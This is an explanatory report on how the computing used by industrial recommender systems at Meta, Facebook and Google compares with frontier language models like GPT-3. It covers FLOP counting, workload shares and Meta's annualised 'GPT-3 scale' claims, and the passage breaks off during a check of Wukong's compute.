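# The computing power used by industrial recommender systems, compared with frontier language models

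## What is being compared, and how is computation counted?

A recommender system, or recommender, is software that predicts how a person will respond to candidate items, such as posts, videos, products or advertisements, and uses the predictions to choose or order what that person sees. Recommenders fill the feeds of Instagram and YouTube, suggest films on Netflix and select the advertisement for each slot. A large language model (LLM) predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of one, and repeats that step to write text, computer code or a chatbot's replies. "Frontier" language models are the most capable ones of their day.

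Industrial recommender systems and frontier language models are both neural networks that run on similar chips in similar data centres, so it makes sense to ask which uses more computing power. The answer depends a good deal on what one counts, and engineers in the two fields count differently.

### What happens on one request

When someone opens Explore, the part of Instagram for discovering new posts, the system must choose from billions of items in very little time. It cannot run a large network on every item, so engineers arrange the work as a funnel, which Meta's *Scaling Instagram Explore Recommendations System* (2023) describes stage by stage.

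The first stage, retrieval, selects a few thousand candidates from the pool. They come from several sources that each supply hundreds, and some of these sources are as simple as a list of trending posts. Another is a "two-tower" network, in which one tower converts information about the user into a vector (a list of numbers) and the other does the same for an item. Training moves a user's vector closer to the vectors of items the user engages with. Since the item tower needs no information about the user, Meta can compute the item vectors ahead of time and only has to search for those closest to the user's vector when a request arrives.

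A light ranking model then scores the thousands of candidates, and a heavy model scores the best 100. For each of these, the heavy model predicts the probability of actions such as a click, a like or a tap on "see less", and a weighted sum combines the probabilities into one score. A final pass removes harmful items and breaks up runs of posts by the same author.

*The Architectural Implications of Facebook's DNN-based Personalized Recommendation* (Gupta, Wu and colleagues, 2019) describes much the same funnel for social media posts, in which the system narrows thousands of candidates to the few tens it shows, within a time limit of tens to hundreds of milliseconds. This affects how computation is counted, because a chatbot's model runs once for each token it writes, while a ranking model must score each candidate, and the computation for one request is spread over several models of very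 different size.

### Embedding tables and the dense network

From about 2016, most industrial ranking models followed one general design, the deep learning recommendation model (DLRM). *Deep Learning Recommendation Model for Personalization and Recommendation Systems* (2019) describes it. The model takes facts about a user and an item as either quantities, such as the user's age, or categories, such as the user's identity, the author of the post or the pages the user follows.

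A category has no numerical meaning, so the model keeps an embedding table for it, with a row of numbers for each possible value. The model looks up the row for each value that applies. If the user follows twenty pages, it fetches twenty rows and adds them together. A small network turns the quantities into a vector of the same length. The model then takes the dot product of every pair of vectors, which measures how closely they point the same way, and feeds the results into a second small network that outputs a probability.

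The entries of the embedding tables are called sparse parameters because the model uses only a few of them for any one example. The weights of the two networks are called dense parameters, and the model uses all of them for every example. Almost all of such a model's parameters are sparse. *Deep Learning Inference in Facebook Data Centers* (Park, Naumov and colleagues, 2018) lists 1 to 10 million dense parameters for a representative recommender and more than 10 billion parameters in its embeddings. A survey, *Embedding Compression in Recommender Systems* (2024), puts the tables of Baidu's advertising system at 10 terabytes.

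Suppose a recommender has tables with 10 billion rows of 100 numbers each, which makes one trillion sparse parameters, and a dense network of 50 million weights. To score one item, it fetches 1,000 rows and adds them up, which takes about 100,000 additions. The dense network then performs one multiplication and one addition per weight, or 100 million operations, so the lookups add only about 0.1% to the total. A language model with one billion parameters, all dense, also performs two operations per weight, so it needs 2 billion operations for each token. The recommender has about a thousand times as many parameters, but scoring one item takes about a twentieth as many operations as processing one token.

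Real systems differ by even more. *Software-Hardware Co-design for Fast and Scalable Training of Deep Learning Recommendation Models* (Mudigere, Hao and colleagues, 2021) reports figures for three models in production at Meta, trained on up to 128 graphics processors (GPUs).

| Model | Parameters | Operations per example | Training examples per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| model-A | 793 billion | 638 million | 1.2 million |
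| model-F | 12 trillion | 5 million | 1.7 million |
| model-I | 332 billion | 60 million | 3.4 million |

Model-F has fifteen times the parameters of model-A but does less than a hundredth of the arithmetic on each example. The parameter count of a "trillion-parameter recommender" therefore reflects how much memory it needs and is almost no use for estimating how much computation it does.

The dense part has since grown a great deal in the largest systems, so the 2021 description of huge tables attached to a tiny network does not fit the newest models well. Meta (2026) describes its Adaptive Ranking Model, which selects advertisements on Instagram, as having on the order of a trillion parameters and a complexity equivalent to roughly 10 billion operations per token in a leading language model. Meta limits the computation by processing the user's history once per request and sharing the result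 among all the candidates, whereas older designs repeated that work for each user–advertisement pair.

### The counting rules

The unit for all of this is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as an addition or a multiplication. FLOP measures a total and FLOP/s a rate; many papers write "FLOPS" for both, and the reader has to work out which is meant. Training totals are so large that researchers often use the petaflop/s-day, or PF-day, the work of a machine running at 10^15 FLOP/s for a day:

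10^15 × 24 × 3,600 = 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP.

A petaFLOP is 10^15 operations, and a PF-day is 86,400 times as large. The labels are easy to confuse. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (Zhai, Liao and colleagues, 2024), a Meta paper on recommenders, uses "PetaFLOP/s-days" on one chart and "PetaFLOPs per day" on others.

For language models there is a shortcut from parameters to computation, which Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, derive as follows. Passing one token forward through the network takes a multiplication and an addition for each parameter, hence 2 FLOP per parameter. Training also needs a backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters and costs about twice as much as the forward pass. That makes 6 FLOP per parameter per token in all:

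training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

inference compute ≈ 2 × active parameters, for each token

Inference means running the finished model for users. Many recent language models use only some of their parameters to process each token, so the rules for both inference and training count only these active parameters.

Both rules leave out most of the computation used for attention, the mechanism by which a language model relates each token to earlier ones. The omitted share is usually small but grows with the length of the text. *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026), a benchmark of computing infrastructure, uses the same factors of 2 and 6 and adds a term for attention that rises with sequence length. In the pretraining described in *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), attention's core operations made up about 2% of the total computation.

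GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI described in 2020, makes a good worked case, and it has become the usual yardstick for claims about recommenders. It has 175 billion parameters, and OpenAI trained it on 300 billion tokens:

6 × (175 × 10^9) × (300 × 10^9) = 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP

(3.15 × 10^23) ÷ (8.64 × 10^19) ≈ 3,646 PF-days

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, uses the unrounded count of 174.6 billion parameters to estimate the model's training compute at 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP, or 3,640 PF-days. A machine running at a steady 10^15 FLOP/s would take about ten years to do that much computation.

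The shortcut fails badly for recommenders. Kaplan and colleagues exclude embeddings from their parameter count, which makes little difference to a large language model and removes nearly everything from a DLRM. Someone who multiplied model-F's 12 trillion parameters by 6 would get 72 trillion FLOP per example, about 14 million times the figure that Mudigere and colleagues report. The safe rule for a recommender is more pedestrian:

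training compute = FLOP per example × number of examples

Model-A uses 638 million FLOP per example and processes 1.2 million examples per second, which is 766 × 10^12 FLOP/s, or about 0.77 PF-days of computation per day.

Multiplying the FLOPs per example by the number of examples gives the training compute, but both figures need checking. A FLOP figure that covers only the forward pass understates training compute by a factor of about three. The amount of data in an "example" also varies. The older practice counts each item shown to a user as one example. Zhai and colleagues instead train on sequences of a user's actions and can emit an example at the end of a request or session, so the model can make many predictions from one pass over the history. Example counts from the two methods are therefore comparable only when the compute per example is also given.

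### Arithmetic and processor time

Companies often disclose how many chips they used and for how long, and say nothing of FLOP. To get from one to the other, one needs the model FLOPs utilisation (MFU), the share of a chip's peak arithmetic rate that the model's own computation uses:

training compute = number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × MFU × seconds

The Beam developers, for example, reached an MFU of 21% in steady pretraining on Nvidia B300 GPUs, assuming a peak of 2.25 × 10^15 FLOP/s per GPU. A thousand of these GPUs at that MFU would deliver about 470 PF-days per day and could repeat GPT-3's training in under eight days, compared with under two days at their peak rate. An estimate that ignores MFU can therefore be several times too high. Recommenders used to be hard to run efficiently, but Meta's *Training GEM at LLM Scale* (2026) reports an MFU of 20–25% for its large advertising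 model, about the same as Beam's.

An MFU is hard to interpret unless the number format is stated, because the hardware's peak rate depends on the format. Each eight-GPU machine that trained model-A has a peak of 156 × 10^12 FLOP/s with 32-bit numbers and 2,496 × 10^12 FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers. Model-A's rate on sixteen of these machines is 31% of their combined 32-bit peak and 2% of their combined 16-bit peak.

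Data-centre studies often use another measure, inference cycles, which is the processor time spent running models for users. A processor uses cycles even while it waits for data, and it waits a lot when running recommenders. Gupta and colleagues measured 0.25 FLOP for every byte read in embedding lookups, against 18 in a typical dense layer. A processor that reads 100 billion bytes a second and has spare arithmetic capacity would therefore perform 25 billion FLOP/s on lookups and 1.8 trillion on the dense layer, a 72-fold difference for the same processor time. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) points out that a GPU's reported utilisation can similarly stay high while MFU falls when memory is the bottleneck.

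Gupta and colleagues found that recommendation took about 79% of AI inference cycles in a Facebook data centre. This is the best-known statistic in this area, and it measures a share of processor time. The share of FLOP could have been quite different, and was probably lower, because the image-recognition networks among the remaining workloads do far more arithmetic per byte.

### Training without an end

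OpenAI trained GPT-3 on a set number of tokens, so its total training computation is that number multiplied by the computation per token. A recommender would soon become outdated if it stopped learning, because new posts and products arrive every minute and people's interests change. Companies therefore keep updating the model on recent user behaviour, a practice called continuous training.

Mudigere and colleagues divide training into two modes. In the offline mode, engineers train a candidate model on a large store of past data as fast as the hardware allows. After deployment, they keep training it online on the data it has served, at a lower rate and with fewer machines. *Rec-Distill* (2026) describes the same sequence, batch training followed by streaming training, as general practice in industrial recommendation and advertising.

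The updates are frequent. Meta was retraining the Explore models every hour in 2023. The advertising recommender in *TAGR* (2026), from the Chinese video company Kuaishou, reaches more than 400 million people a day. It trains continually on small batches and periodically sends its new parameters to the serving machines. *Near-Zero-Overhead Freshness for Recommendation Systems via Inference-Side Model Updates* (2025) describes a schedule of small adjustments within the hour, a full synchronisation every hour, and complete retraining after days or weeks if the design changes.

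It is hard to define a single training run for a recommender that keeps learning in service. Counting only the offline phase leaves out this later training, but a count that includes it can't be completed until the model stops learning. Distillation adds another difficulty. In the Rec-Distill pipeline, a smaller "student" model learns from the predictions of a large "teacher" model, and it is debatable whether the student's total should include the teacher's computation.

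Zhai and colleagues deal with the problem by reporting annualised compute, the amount that continuous training would use over 365 days at a given daily rate. On that basis, they place their largest tested recommender close to GPT-3. GPT-3's training took 3,640 PF-days, which is almost exactly 10 PF-days per day when spread over a year, so any recommender that trains at that rate matches GPT-3's training compute after a year.

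An annualised figure is a reasonable way to describe a computing budget, but a less reliable way to describe a model, because the choice of a year is arbitrary. If engineers replace the model after three months, the annualised figure is four times the computation they used on it, and if they keep it for two years, it is half.

### Runs, years and fleets

A single recommender is also a small part of what a platform operates. Instagram alone had more than 1,000 models in production, according to Meta's *Journey to 1000 Models* (2025). Separate models rank the main feeds, comments, notifications and suggested tags, and each stage of the funnel has its own models. Engineers also run many experimental variants, with more than ten launches a week. About 20,000 models were receiving updates, according to @Scale (2025), Meta's engineering conference.

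Published figures may cover one run, one model over a year, or a whole fleet of models, and these totals can differ greatly. For example, a hypothetical company might have 1,000 recommenders, each of which began with an offline run of 30 PF-days and now trains continuously at 1 PF-day per day. A year of continuous training then uses 365 PF-days for one model and 365,000 PF-days for the fleet.

| What is counted | Training compute | Compared with GPT-3 |
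|---|---|---|
| One offline run | 30 PF-days | under 1% |
| One model over a year of continuous training | 365 PF-days | 10% |
| All 1,000 models over that year | 365,000 PF-days | 100 times |

All three rows describe the same company. Comparing the last row with GPT-3 would make a thousand modest models look like one giant model. Real fleet figures are often broader still, because they may include the computing used to serve users. The fair comparison for a recommender fleet is everything a language-model developer runs, including its chatbot traffic and abandoned experiments.

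## How much of the large platforms' AI computing did recommendation take before chatbots?

Nearly all the evidence for the years before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 comes from two companies. At Facebook (renamed Meta in 2021), recommendation took about four-fifths of the processor time for running AI models and more than half of the computing for training them. At Google, it took about a quarter of the company's AI chips between 2019 and 2022. Later papers repeat the Facebook figures with changes in wording, and some present them as though they applied to the whole industry.

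### Facebook's inference cycles

The 79% figure comes from a chart in which Gupta and colleagues divide Facebook's AI inference cycles by type of model. Recommendation's share is "up to 79%" in the paper's text and "over 79%" in the caption, so "about 79%" is the safest reading. The paper is also inconsistent about where the cycles were measured, referring in some sentences to one production data centre and in others to Facebook's data centres in general. It came out in June 2019, so the data are from then or a little earlier.

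Facebook ran these models on ordinary server processors (CPUs) from three Intel generations, Haswell, Broadwell and Skylake. In 2018, Hazelwood, Bird and colleagues reported in *Applied Machine Learning at Facebook* that the company relied mainly on CPUs for inference, that ranking services such as News Feed dominated the load, and that computer vision needed only a small fraction of the resources. This agrees qualitatively with the later percentage. Most of the inference ran on similar processors, so recommendation's share of cycles is a fair guide to its share of inference servers.

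Facebook may have had hundreds of recommenders in use, but three classes of them took up to 65% of all AI inference cycles, and the other recommenders took about 14%. Gupta and colleagues call the three classes RMC1, RMC2 and RMC3. RMC1 is a light model for early filtering. RMC2 and RMC3 do the later ranking; RMC2 has many more embedding tables, and RMC3 has a larger dense network.

A year later, *Cross-Stack Workload Characterization of Deep Recommendation Systems* (Hsia, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) gave the share for Facebook's whole fleet as "over 80%". This appears to be the earlier 79% rounded up. The paper cites the earlier one for the figure, and three of its six authors worked on both, so the 80% is the same measurement and adds no evidence.

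Hsia and colleagues, citing Hazelwood and colleagues, also state that Facebook's recommenders need more than ten times the inference capacity of its vision and language models. The two figures may not be consistent. If recommendation took 79% of cycles, it took 3.8 times as much as everything else combined. A gap of more than tenfold would leave vision and language with less than 8% of all cycles, and other kinds of models would have to use the remaining 13% or more. Alternatively, the balance may have changed between the two papers.

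### Facebook's training

Deep learning recommendation models accounted for more than half of the training demand in Facebook's data centres, according to *Deep Learning Training in Facebook Data Centers* (Naumov, Kim and colleagues, 2020). Hsia and colleagues cite this paper for their figure of "over 50%". "Demand" here seems to mean server capacity, because the 2020 paper's growth chart plots "server compute demand".

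Later that year, *Understanding Training Efficiency of Deep Learning Recommendation Models at Scale* (Acun, Murphy and colleagues, 2020) gave the share as more than 50% of "total AI training cycles". Both papers come from Facebook and have an author in common, so this is probably the same estimate in a different unit.

Something similar may have happened to the growth figures. Naumov and colleagues report that all AI training at Facebook used over four times as much computing after 18 months, while the number of distributed training jobs rose by up to seven times. Acun and colleagues give the same multiples for recommenders alone, also over 18 months. If both accounts are right, recommendation training grew about as fast as AI training overall, so its share stayed roughly level. Either way, the number of jobs grew faster than the computing, which suggests that Facebook was adding training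 runs rather than making the average run bigger.

The training share is harder to interpret than the inference share because Facebook trained recommenders and other models on different hardware. According to Acun and colleagues, it trained most recommenders on CPU servers, which had enough memory for the embedding tables, and trained vision and language models on machines with eight GPUs. Naumov and colleagues list typical 32-bit rates of about 20 × 10^12 FLOP/s for eight CPUs and 100 × 10^12 FLOP/s for eight accelerators. At that rate, a server with two CPUs would reach about 5 × 10^12 FLOP/s.

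If a company divided its training hours equally between two-CPU servers for recommenders and eight-GPU servers for everything else, recommendation would take 50% of the server time but, at those peak rates, about 5% of the FLOP. Facebook's real proportions were certainly different, but the example shows how much recommendation's share depends on how one weighs an hour on a CPU against an hour on a GPU.

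Some of that CPU time would otherwise have gone unused. Hazelwood and colleagues note that Facebook's traffic varies over the day, leaving many CPUs free for training during quiet hours. Moving recommenders to GPUs brought uneven gains. In tests by Acun and colleagues, an eight-GPU server trained two production recommenders with 4.3 and 2.8 times the throughput per watt of CPU servers, but a third scaled poorly because its tables did not fit in the GPUs' memory.

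### Google's AI chips

Google provides independent evidence through its published breakdowns of the work on its tensor processing units (TPUs), the chips it designs for neural networks. *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017) gives the oldest breakdown, for the first TPU, which ran models but did not train them. In July 2016, multilayer perceptrons occupied 61% of the deployed chips, recurrent networks 29% and convolutional networks 5%.

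A multilayer perceptron is a stack of fully connected layers. Recommenders contain such stacks, but so do many other systems, and the paper does not equate the two. The only application of this type it names is RankBrain, which Google used in web search. Jouppi, Kurian and colleagues (2023) repeat the 61% figure in *TPU v4* under a new label, "MLP/DLRM". The original paper does not show that recommendation took 61% of Google's AI inference in 2016, though someone who saw only the later table could easily conclude that it did. Hsia and colleagues nonetheless cite the original paper when they suggest that Google's demands resembled Facebook's.

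The 2023 paper's later figures are better evidence because the paper explicitly states that recommendation models make up a quarter of Google's machine learning workload. It lists advertising, search ranking, YouTube and the Google Play app store as the main uses. The models' share of the workload was 27% in April 2019, 25% in February 2020 and 24% in October 2022.

Each of these figures covers a different generation of chip and a different mix of training and inference, so the fall from 61% to 27% is not a trend in any one quantity. Even the last three figures may be similar partly by chance.

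The October 2022 figure is the most useful for training. It covers 30 days of training on TPU v4, Google's newest chip at the time, and Google did over 90% of its training on TPUs. Large language models used 31% of the chips in use, and BERT, an earlier family of language models, used another 26%. So language models had already overtaken recommenders in this part of Google's training a month before ChatGPT appeared, though the count leaves out any recommenders still training on older TPUs.

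The published shares are as follows. The Facebook dates are those of publication, and the Google dates are those of the measurement.

| Company | Date | Quantity measured | Recommendation's share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | July 2016 | First-generation TPUs in use, inference | At most part of the 61% for multilayer perceptrons | Jouppi and colleagues, 2017 |
| Google | April 2019 | TPU v3 chips in use, training and inference | 27% | Jouppi and colleagues, 2023 |
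| Facebook | June 2019 | AI inference cycles | About 79% | Gupta and colleagues |
| Google | February 2020 | TPU v4 Lite chips in use, inference | 25% | Jouppi and colleagues, 2023 |
| Facebook | March 2020 | AI training demand | More than 50% | Naumov and colleagues |
| Facebook | November 2020 | AI training cycles | More than 50% | Acun and colleagues |
| Google | October 2022 | TPU v4 chips in use, training | 24% | Jouppi and colleagues, 2023 |

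None of these rows measures FLOP.

### Meta's AI power

*Sustainable AI*, a 2022 conference paper by Wu, Raghavendra and colleagues, divides the electrical power capacity of Meta's AI infrastructure roughly 10:20:70 between experimentation, training and inference. The 70% covers inference for all kinds of AI, not just recommendation. However, the paper also reports that six models accounted for the vast majority of the computing for inference. Five were recommenders and the sixth was a language model for translation.

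One can combine the power split with the earlier shares to get a rough total. If recommendation took 79% of inference power and 50% of training power, those two parts would come to

0.70 × 79% + 0.20 × 50% ≈ 65%

of Meta's AI power capacity, before adding any experimentation. This treats cycles as if they were power and assumes that the 2019 inference share still held two years later. As an estimate of recommendation's place in the company around 2020, "about two-thirds or more" seems reasonable, but it is a good deal softer than the 79%.

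Wu and colleagues found that training and inference each accounted for about half the carbon footprint of a typical large recommender at Meta, whereas inference accounted for 65% of the translation model's. For one recommender, they also counted the energy used to store and prepare data, work that a FLOP count would mostly miss. This was 31% of the total, compared with 29% for experimentation and training together and 40% for inference.

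### Why the cycles did not add up to large FLOP totals

Part of the explanation is that processors wait a lot for data when looking up embeddings. Processors keep recently used data in a small, fast memory called a cache. The rows of an embedding table are scattered, and the model seldom uses the same row twice in quick succession, so the processor often has to fetch data from main memory instead, which is called a cache miss. Gupta and colleagues counted 8 cache misses per thousand instructions for embedding lookups, compared with 0.5 for a recurrent layer and 0.06 for a convolutional one. Park and colleagues found that lookups perform only one or two operations for each number read, while an image-recognition network performs about 300 for each weight.

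The same arithmetic can also take different amounts of processor time. Facebook ran several models on each server to keep it busy, and they competed for memory. When Gupta and colleagues ran eight copies of a recommender at once on a Broadwell server, each prediction used the same number of FLOP but took 1.3 times as long with RMC1, 1.6 times as long with RMC3 and 2.6 times as long with RMC2, the model with many tables.

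Waiting on lookups accounts for only part of recommendation's computing time, however. Lookups took nearly 15% of Facebook's AI inference cycles, about a fifth of recommendation's 79%. They made up 80% of RMC2's running time, but RMC3 spent over 96% of its time on matrix arithmetic. Google's TPU v4 has dedicated circuits for embeddings, and on one of Google's production recommenders those circuits were originally idle about a quarter of the time because the dense network was the bottleneck.

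The size of the models matters at least as much. Anderson, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *First-Generation Inference Accelerator Deployment at Facebook*, compare several of the company's models directly:

| Model | Parameters | FLOP listed | Work covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simpler recommender | 70 billion | 0.02 billion | One batch, as labelled |
| More complex recommender | Over 100 billion | 0.1 billion | One batch, as labelled |
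| Image classifier | 44 million | 15.6 billion | One image |
| Language model | 558 million | 20 billion | 32 tokens |

The recommender figures make more sense per item than per batch. A batch contains 32 to 64 items, and the dense layers have tens of millions of weights, according to the paper. At two operations per weight, even 10 million weights would need 0.02 billion FLOP for a single item.

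On that reading, scoring a page of 180 candidates takes 3.6 billion FLOP with the simpler recommender, a quarter of the arithmetic needed to classify one photograph. The more complex recommender takes 18 billion, slightly more than classifying one photograph takes. If the paper's label is right, both recommenders did far less arithmetic.

Facebook needed so many servers because it made so many of these small predictions. Wu and colleagues reported trillions of inferences a day across Meta. If each inference scores one item, a trillion of them take 2 × 10^19 FLOP, or 0.23 PF-days, at 0.02 billion FLOP each, and 1.2 PF-days at 0.1 billion FLOP each. The larger figure is about a three-thousandth of GPT-3's training compute.

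Recommendation's share of FLOP could have been lower than its 79% share of inference cycles. Recommendation used 3.8 times as many cycles as the other models, so if the others did 3.8 times as much arithmetic per cycle, the two groups would have performed equal numbers of FLOP. If the others did ten times as much per cycle, recommendation's share of FLOP would be 27%. The intensity figures make a difference of this kind plausible but do not establish its size. A measured share of FLOP for Facebook's fleet would be much better evidence than any conversion from cycles.

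Google's shares of chips may also differ from its shares of arithmetic. *TPU v4* reports that PaLM, a Google language model with 540 billion parameters, sustained 57.8% of the chips' peak arithmetic rate over 50 days of training. If all of Google's large language models matched that percentage in October 2022 and its recommenders reached 20%, the language models, with 31% of the chips against 24%, would have done 3.7 times as many FLOP. The 20% is a guess, but the recommenders would have needed about 75% to do as many FLOP as the language models.

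Individual training runs at Meta were small too. Wu and colleagues report that the median production run took 2.96 GPU-days, meaning the work of one GPU for that many days, and that a run at the 99th percentile took up to 125. These figures cover all kinds of model. Even if every GPU had been an Nvidia A100 working constantly at its 16-bit peak of 312 × 10^12 FLOP/s, 125 GPU-days would amount to

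125 × 0.312 = 39 PF-days,

or about 1% of GPT-3's training compute. Real runs would have fallen well short of the peak. There were exceptions at the top, including trillion-parameter models in Meta's research cluster that needed more than 500 GPU-days, or at least 156 PF-days on the same generous assumption.

Small training runs added up to a large workload because companies repeated them often. Meta, for example, trained the models behind its search service every hour. Wu and colleagues counted all the offline and online training for each of the six large models, including experiments, and found an average carbon footprint about a third of that of GPT-3's training. Carbon is a poor measure of FLOP because it also depends on the efficiency of the chips and the source of the electricity. But the comparison shows that a recommender's total computing over its working life could be substantial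 even if each run was small.

### Whether other hyperscalers were similar

Recommendation took 80% of AI inference at Facebook, but the available evidence suggests that the share was lower at Google, so the figure should not be applied to all hyperscalers (the companies that run the largest data centres, such as Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta, formerly Facebook). In February 2020, recommendation took about 25% of one generation of Google's inference chips. That figure leaves out whatever Google ran on CPUs and other TPUs, so the true gap between the two companies may have been smaller. Some gap is plausible because Google also ran translation, speech and image services, while Facebook's main products were feeds and the advertisements in them.

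The evidence for other companies is thinner. Hsia and colleagues write that similar capacity demands exist at Google, Amazon, Alibaba and Baidu. For Amazon, they cite a McKinsey report on business uses of AI. For Alibaba, they cite papers introducing two models that predict clicks on advertisements, and for Baidu, a paper on a system that trains such a model on a single machine. Papers like these show that a company uses large recommenders, but not how much of its computing fleet they take up.

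Commercial importance is also a poor proxy for computing use. Gupta and colleagues quote outside estimates that recommendations drove up to 35% of Amazon's revenue, 75% of the films people watched on Netflix and 60% of the videos they watched on YouTube. These percentages don't measure how many servers the recommendations took, and a model that needs little computing can produce a very profitable list of products.

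*Great Power, Great Responsibility* (2022), a paper on the energy use of language models, cites estimates from Nvidia and Amazon that inference makes up 80% or more of the demand for AI computing. These estimates are easily confused with Facebook's 80%, but they compare inference with training. They cover every use of a finished model, including translation and speech recognition, and do not include a separate share for recommendation.

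Amazon and Microsoft also rent out computing to other companies, so much of the AI work in their data centres is done for customers. A retailer might use rented machines for recommendation, and a hospital for reading scans. Applying Facebook's 79% to those clouds would assume that their customers as a whole needed the same mix of models as a social network.

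## What did Meta mean by recommenders trained at "GPT-3 scale"?

In early 2024, two groups at Meta reported recommenders whose training compute reached the scale of GPT-3's. Both groups were referring to the compute that a year of continuous training would use, and their experiments were smaller. One group disclosed that its largest run used 160 PF-days, about one twenty-third of the compute used to train GPT-3.

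The two systems are HSTU (Hierarchical Sequential Transduction Units), from Zhai and colleagues, and Wukong, which Zhang, Luo and colleagues describe in *Wukong* (2024). Both teams were looking for a scaling law, a regular relation between training compute and model quality. Kaplan and colleagues had found one for language models in 2020, but traditional recommenders stopped improving beyond a certain size. Both teams used the comparison with GPT-3 to show how far they could scale up the new designs and still see improvement.

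### HSTU's compute

HSTU treats a person's history as a sequence in which items alternate with the person's responses to them, much as a language model treats text as a sequence of tokens. To rank a new item, it predicts the response that would come next. Zhai and colleagues judged ranking quality by normalized entropy, a measure of prediction error. They regard a change of 0.001 as significant, and on their fitted line each tenfold increase in compute lowers the error by about 0.012.

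In the abstract, Zhai and colleagues describe this improvement as continuing "up to GPT-3/LLaMa-2 scale", without mentioning that the compute is totalled over a year. They add in the results that the total is "normalized over 365 days as we use a standard streaming training setting". The slides they presented in July 2024 also omit this qualification and give the scale as "GPT-3 175b/LLaMa-2 70b". Anyone who read only the abstract or the slides could reasonably think that Meta had done a single training run as large as GPT-3's.

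The size of the claim can be checked against a chart of ranking quality. Its horizontal axis shows training compute in "PetaFLOPs per day" and ends at 1,000,000:

1,000,000 × 10^15 = 10^21 FLOP per day, or 11.6 PF-days per day

10^21 × 365 = 3.65 × 10^23 FLOP per year

That is 16% more than GPT-3's 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP. The largest model may have used somewhat less, since the axis may extend past the last data point. GPT-3's total, spread over a year, is about 860,000 petaFLOPs per day, just below the end of the axis, which fits the description "close to" GPT-3.

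The unit matters because if the axis were in PF-days, its last label would mean 275 times GPT-3's training compute every day, which nobody has suggested. The comparison with GPT-3 works only for ranking, because the retrieval charts end at 100,000 petaFLOPs per day, and a year at that rate is about 12% of GPT-3's training compute.

LLaMa-2, the other model in the comparison, is a family of language models that Meta released in 2023. Its largest version used a good deal more compute than GPT-3. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the largest Llama 3 model took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, almost 50 times as much as the largest Llama 2, so the largest Llama 2 took roughly 8 × 10^23 FLOP. The hardware figures in *Llama 2* (2023) are consistent with this. The largest model took about 1.7 million of the family's 3.3 million GPU-hours, which at that estimate means an MFU of about 42% on A100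 GPUs.

A year of training at the end of HSTU's ranking axis therefore uses slightly more compute than GPT-3 did and less than half as much as Llama 2. The two language models look close together on the paper's historical chart because its scale is logarithmic and runs from 0.01 to 10,000 PF-days.

### How many GPUs that takes

An Nvidia H100, the leading data-centre GPU when the papers appeared, has a peak of about 990 × 10^12 FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers. At an MFU of 30%, the number needed for 10^21 FLOP per day is

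10^21 ÷ (0.30 × 990 × 10^12 × 86,400) ≈ 39.

So about 40 H100s running all year would do as much arithmetic as training GPT-3 took. The 30% is an assumption, and HSTU may have achieved less, since Zhai and colleagues describe its attention step as limited by memory. At 10%, it would take about 120 H100s.

Meta had more than enough hardware to train at this scale. In a comparison of smaller models, Zhai and colleagues used 64 to 256 H100s per job and trained on the equivalent of 100 billion traditional examples. The ranking networks had only three layers, so this was not the largest test. But 256 H100s at 30% MFU could perform GPT-3's training computation in about seven weeks. *LLaTTE* (2026), a later scaling study of advertising recommenders, trained its models on a cluster of similar size, with 128 H100s.

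The annual figure is therefore quite believable, but it doesn't show how large the biggest HSTU experiment was, because that depends on the number of days of training. Thirty days at 10^21 FLOP per day would be 3 × 10^22 FLOP, just under a tenth of GPT-3's training compute.

### A small network reading long histories

Zhai and colleagues report deploying HSTU-based recommenders with 1.5 trillion parameters on several parts of a platform with billions of users. In a live test, the new ranking model raised the main measure of engagement by 12.4%. Nearly all of the 1.5 trillion parameters are sparse and add little arithmetic, so they don't explain the GPT-3-sized compute.

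The largest model tested had 24 layers, vectors of 1,024 numbers and histories of up to 8,192 entries. If its attention heads together are as wide as the vectors, as they were in the paper's speed tests, this design gives an estimate of about 5.2 million dense parameters per layer, or about 126 million across all 24. GPT-3 has roughly 1,400 times as many.

The computation comes from the length of the histories. For one history of full length, the usual 6 FLOP per weight per entry gives

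6 × (126 × 10^6) × 8,192 ≈ 6 × 10^12 FLOP.

Attention would add about 10 × 10^12 FLOP per history, or around 60% of the total, whereas it is a small share of the compute in most language-model training. At 16 × 10^12 FLOP per history, 10^21 FLOP per day is enough to train on about 60 million full-length histories. The actual number could be higher, because the training method shortens many of the long histories.

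The slides by Zhai and colleagues compare the 300 billion tokens used to train GPT-3 with the 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion tokens that recommender systems generate every day. Sixty million full histories contain about 0.5 trillion entries, at most 0.5% of that daily volume, so the amount of data users produce is a poor guide to the amount of computation used in training.

The deployed models' compute is less clear. In the results, Zhai and colleagues refer to their historical chart for the compute of the largest models they could test, but the chart's caption describes the plotted recommenders as deployed models. These may have been the same models, but if not, the model that served users may have used compute at a lower rate during training than the largest experiment. Serving was a separate problem, which the team handled with a method that shares computation among the candidates.

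### Wukong's 160 PF-days

Wukong stays closer to the older DLRM but repeats the pairwise dot products in many stacked layers. The first layer can capture combinations of two features, such as a user's age and a video's topic. The next can combine those pairs, so the number of features that can interact doubles with each layer.

Zhang and colleagues kept the embedding tables at 627 billion parameters and enlarged only the dense network, from 0.53 billion to 108 billion FLOP per example. Each fourfold increase reduced prediction error by roughly 0.1%. The DLRM they tested for comparison stopped improving at around 31 billion FLOP per example.

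They posted the first version of the paper on 4 March 2024. Its abstract made the same comparison with GPT-3 and LLaMa-2 as the HSTU paper. A footnote gave the actual compute of the run as 160 PF-days and explained that the authors had projected it to 365 days. In FLOP, the run comes to

160 × (8.64 × 10^19) ≈ 1.4 × 10^22,

and GPT-3's 3,640 PF-days are about 23 times as much. OpenAI trained GPT-3 in eight sizes, and the nearest match is one of the smaller ones. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* lists 139 PF-days for the version with 6.7 billion parameters and 268 for the one with 13 billion.

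The 160 PF-days can be checked, because Zhang and colleagues also give the size of the dataset, 146 billion examples:

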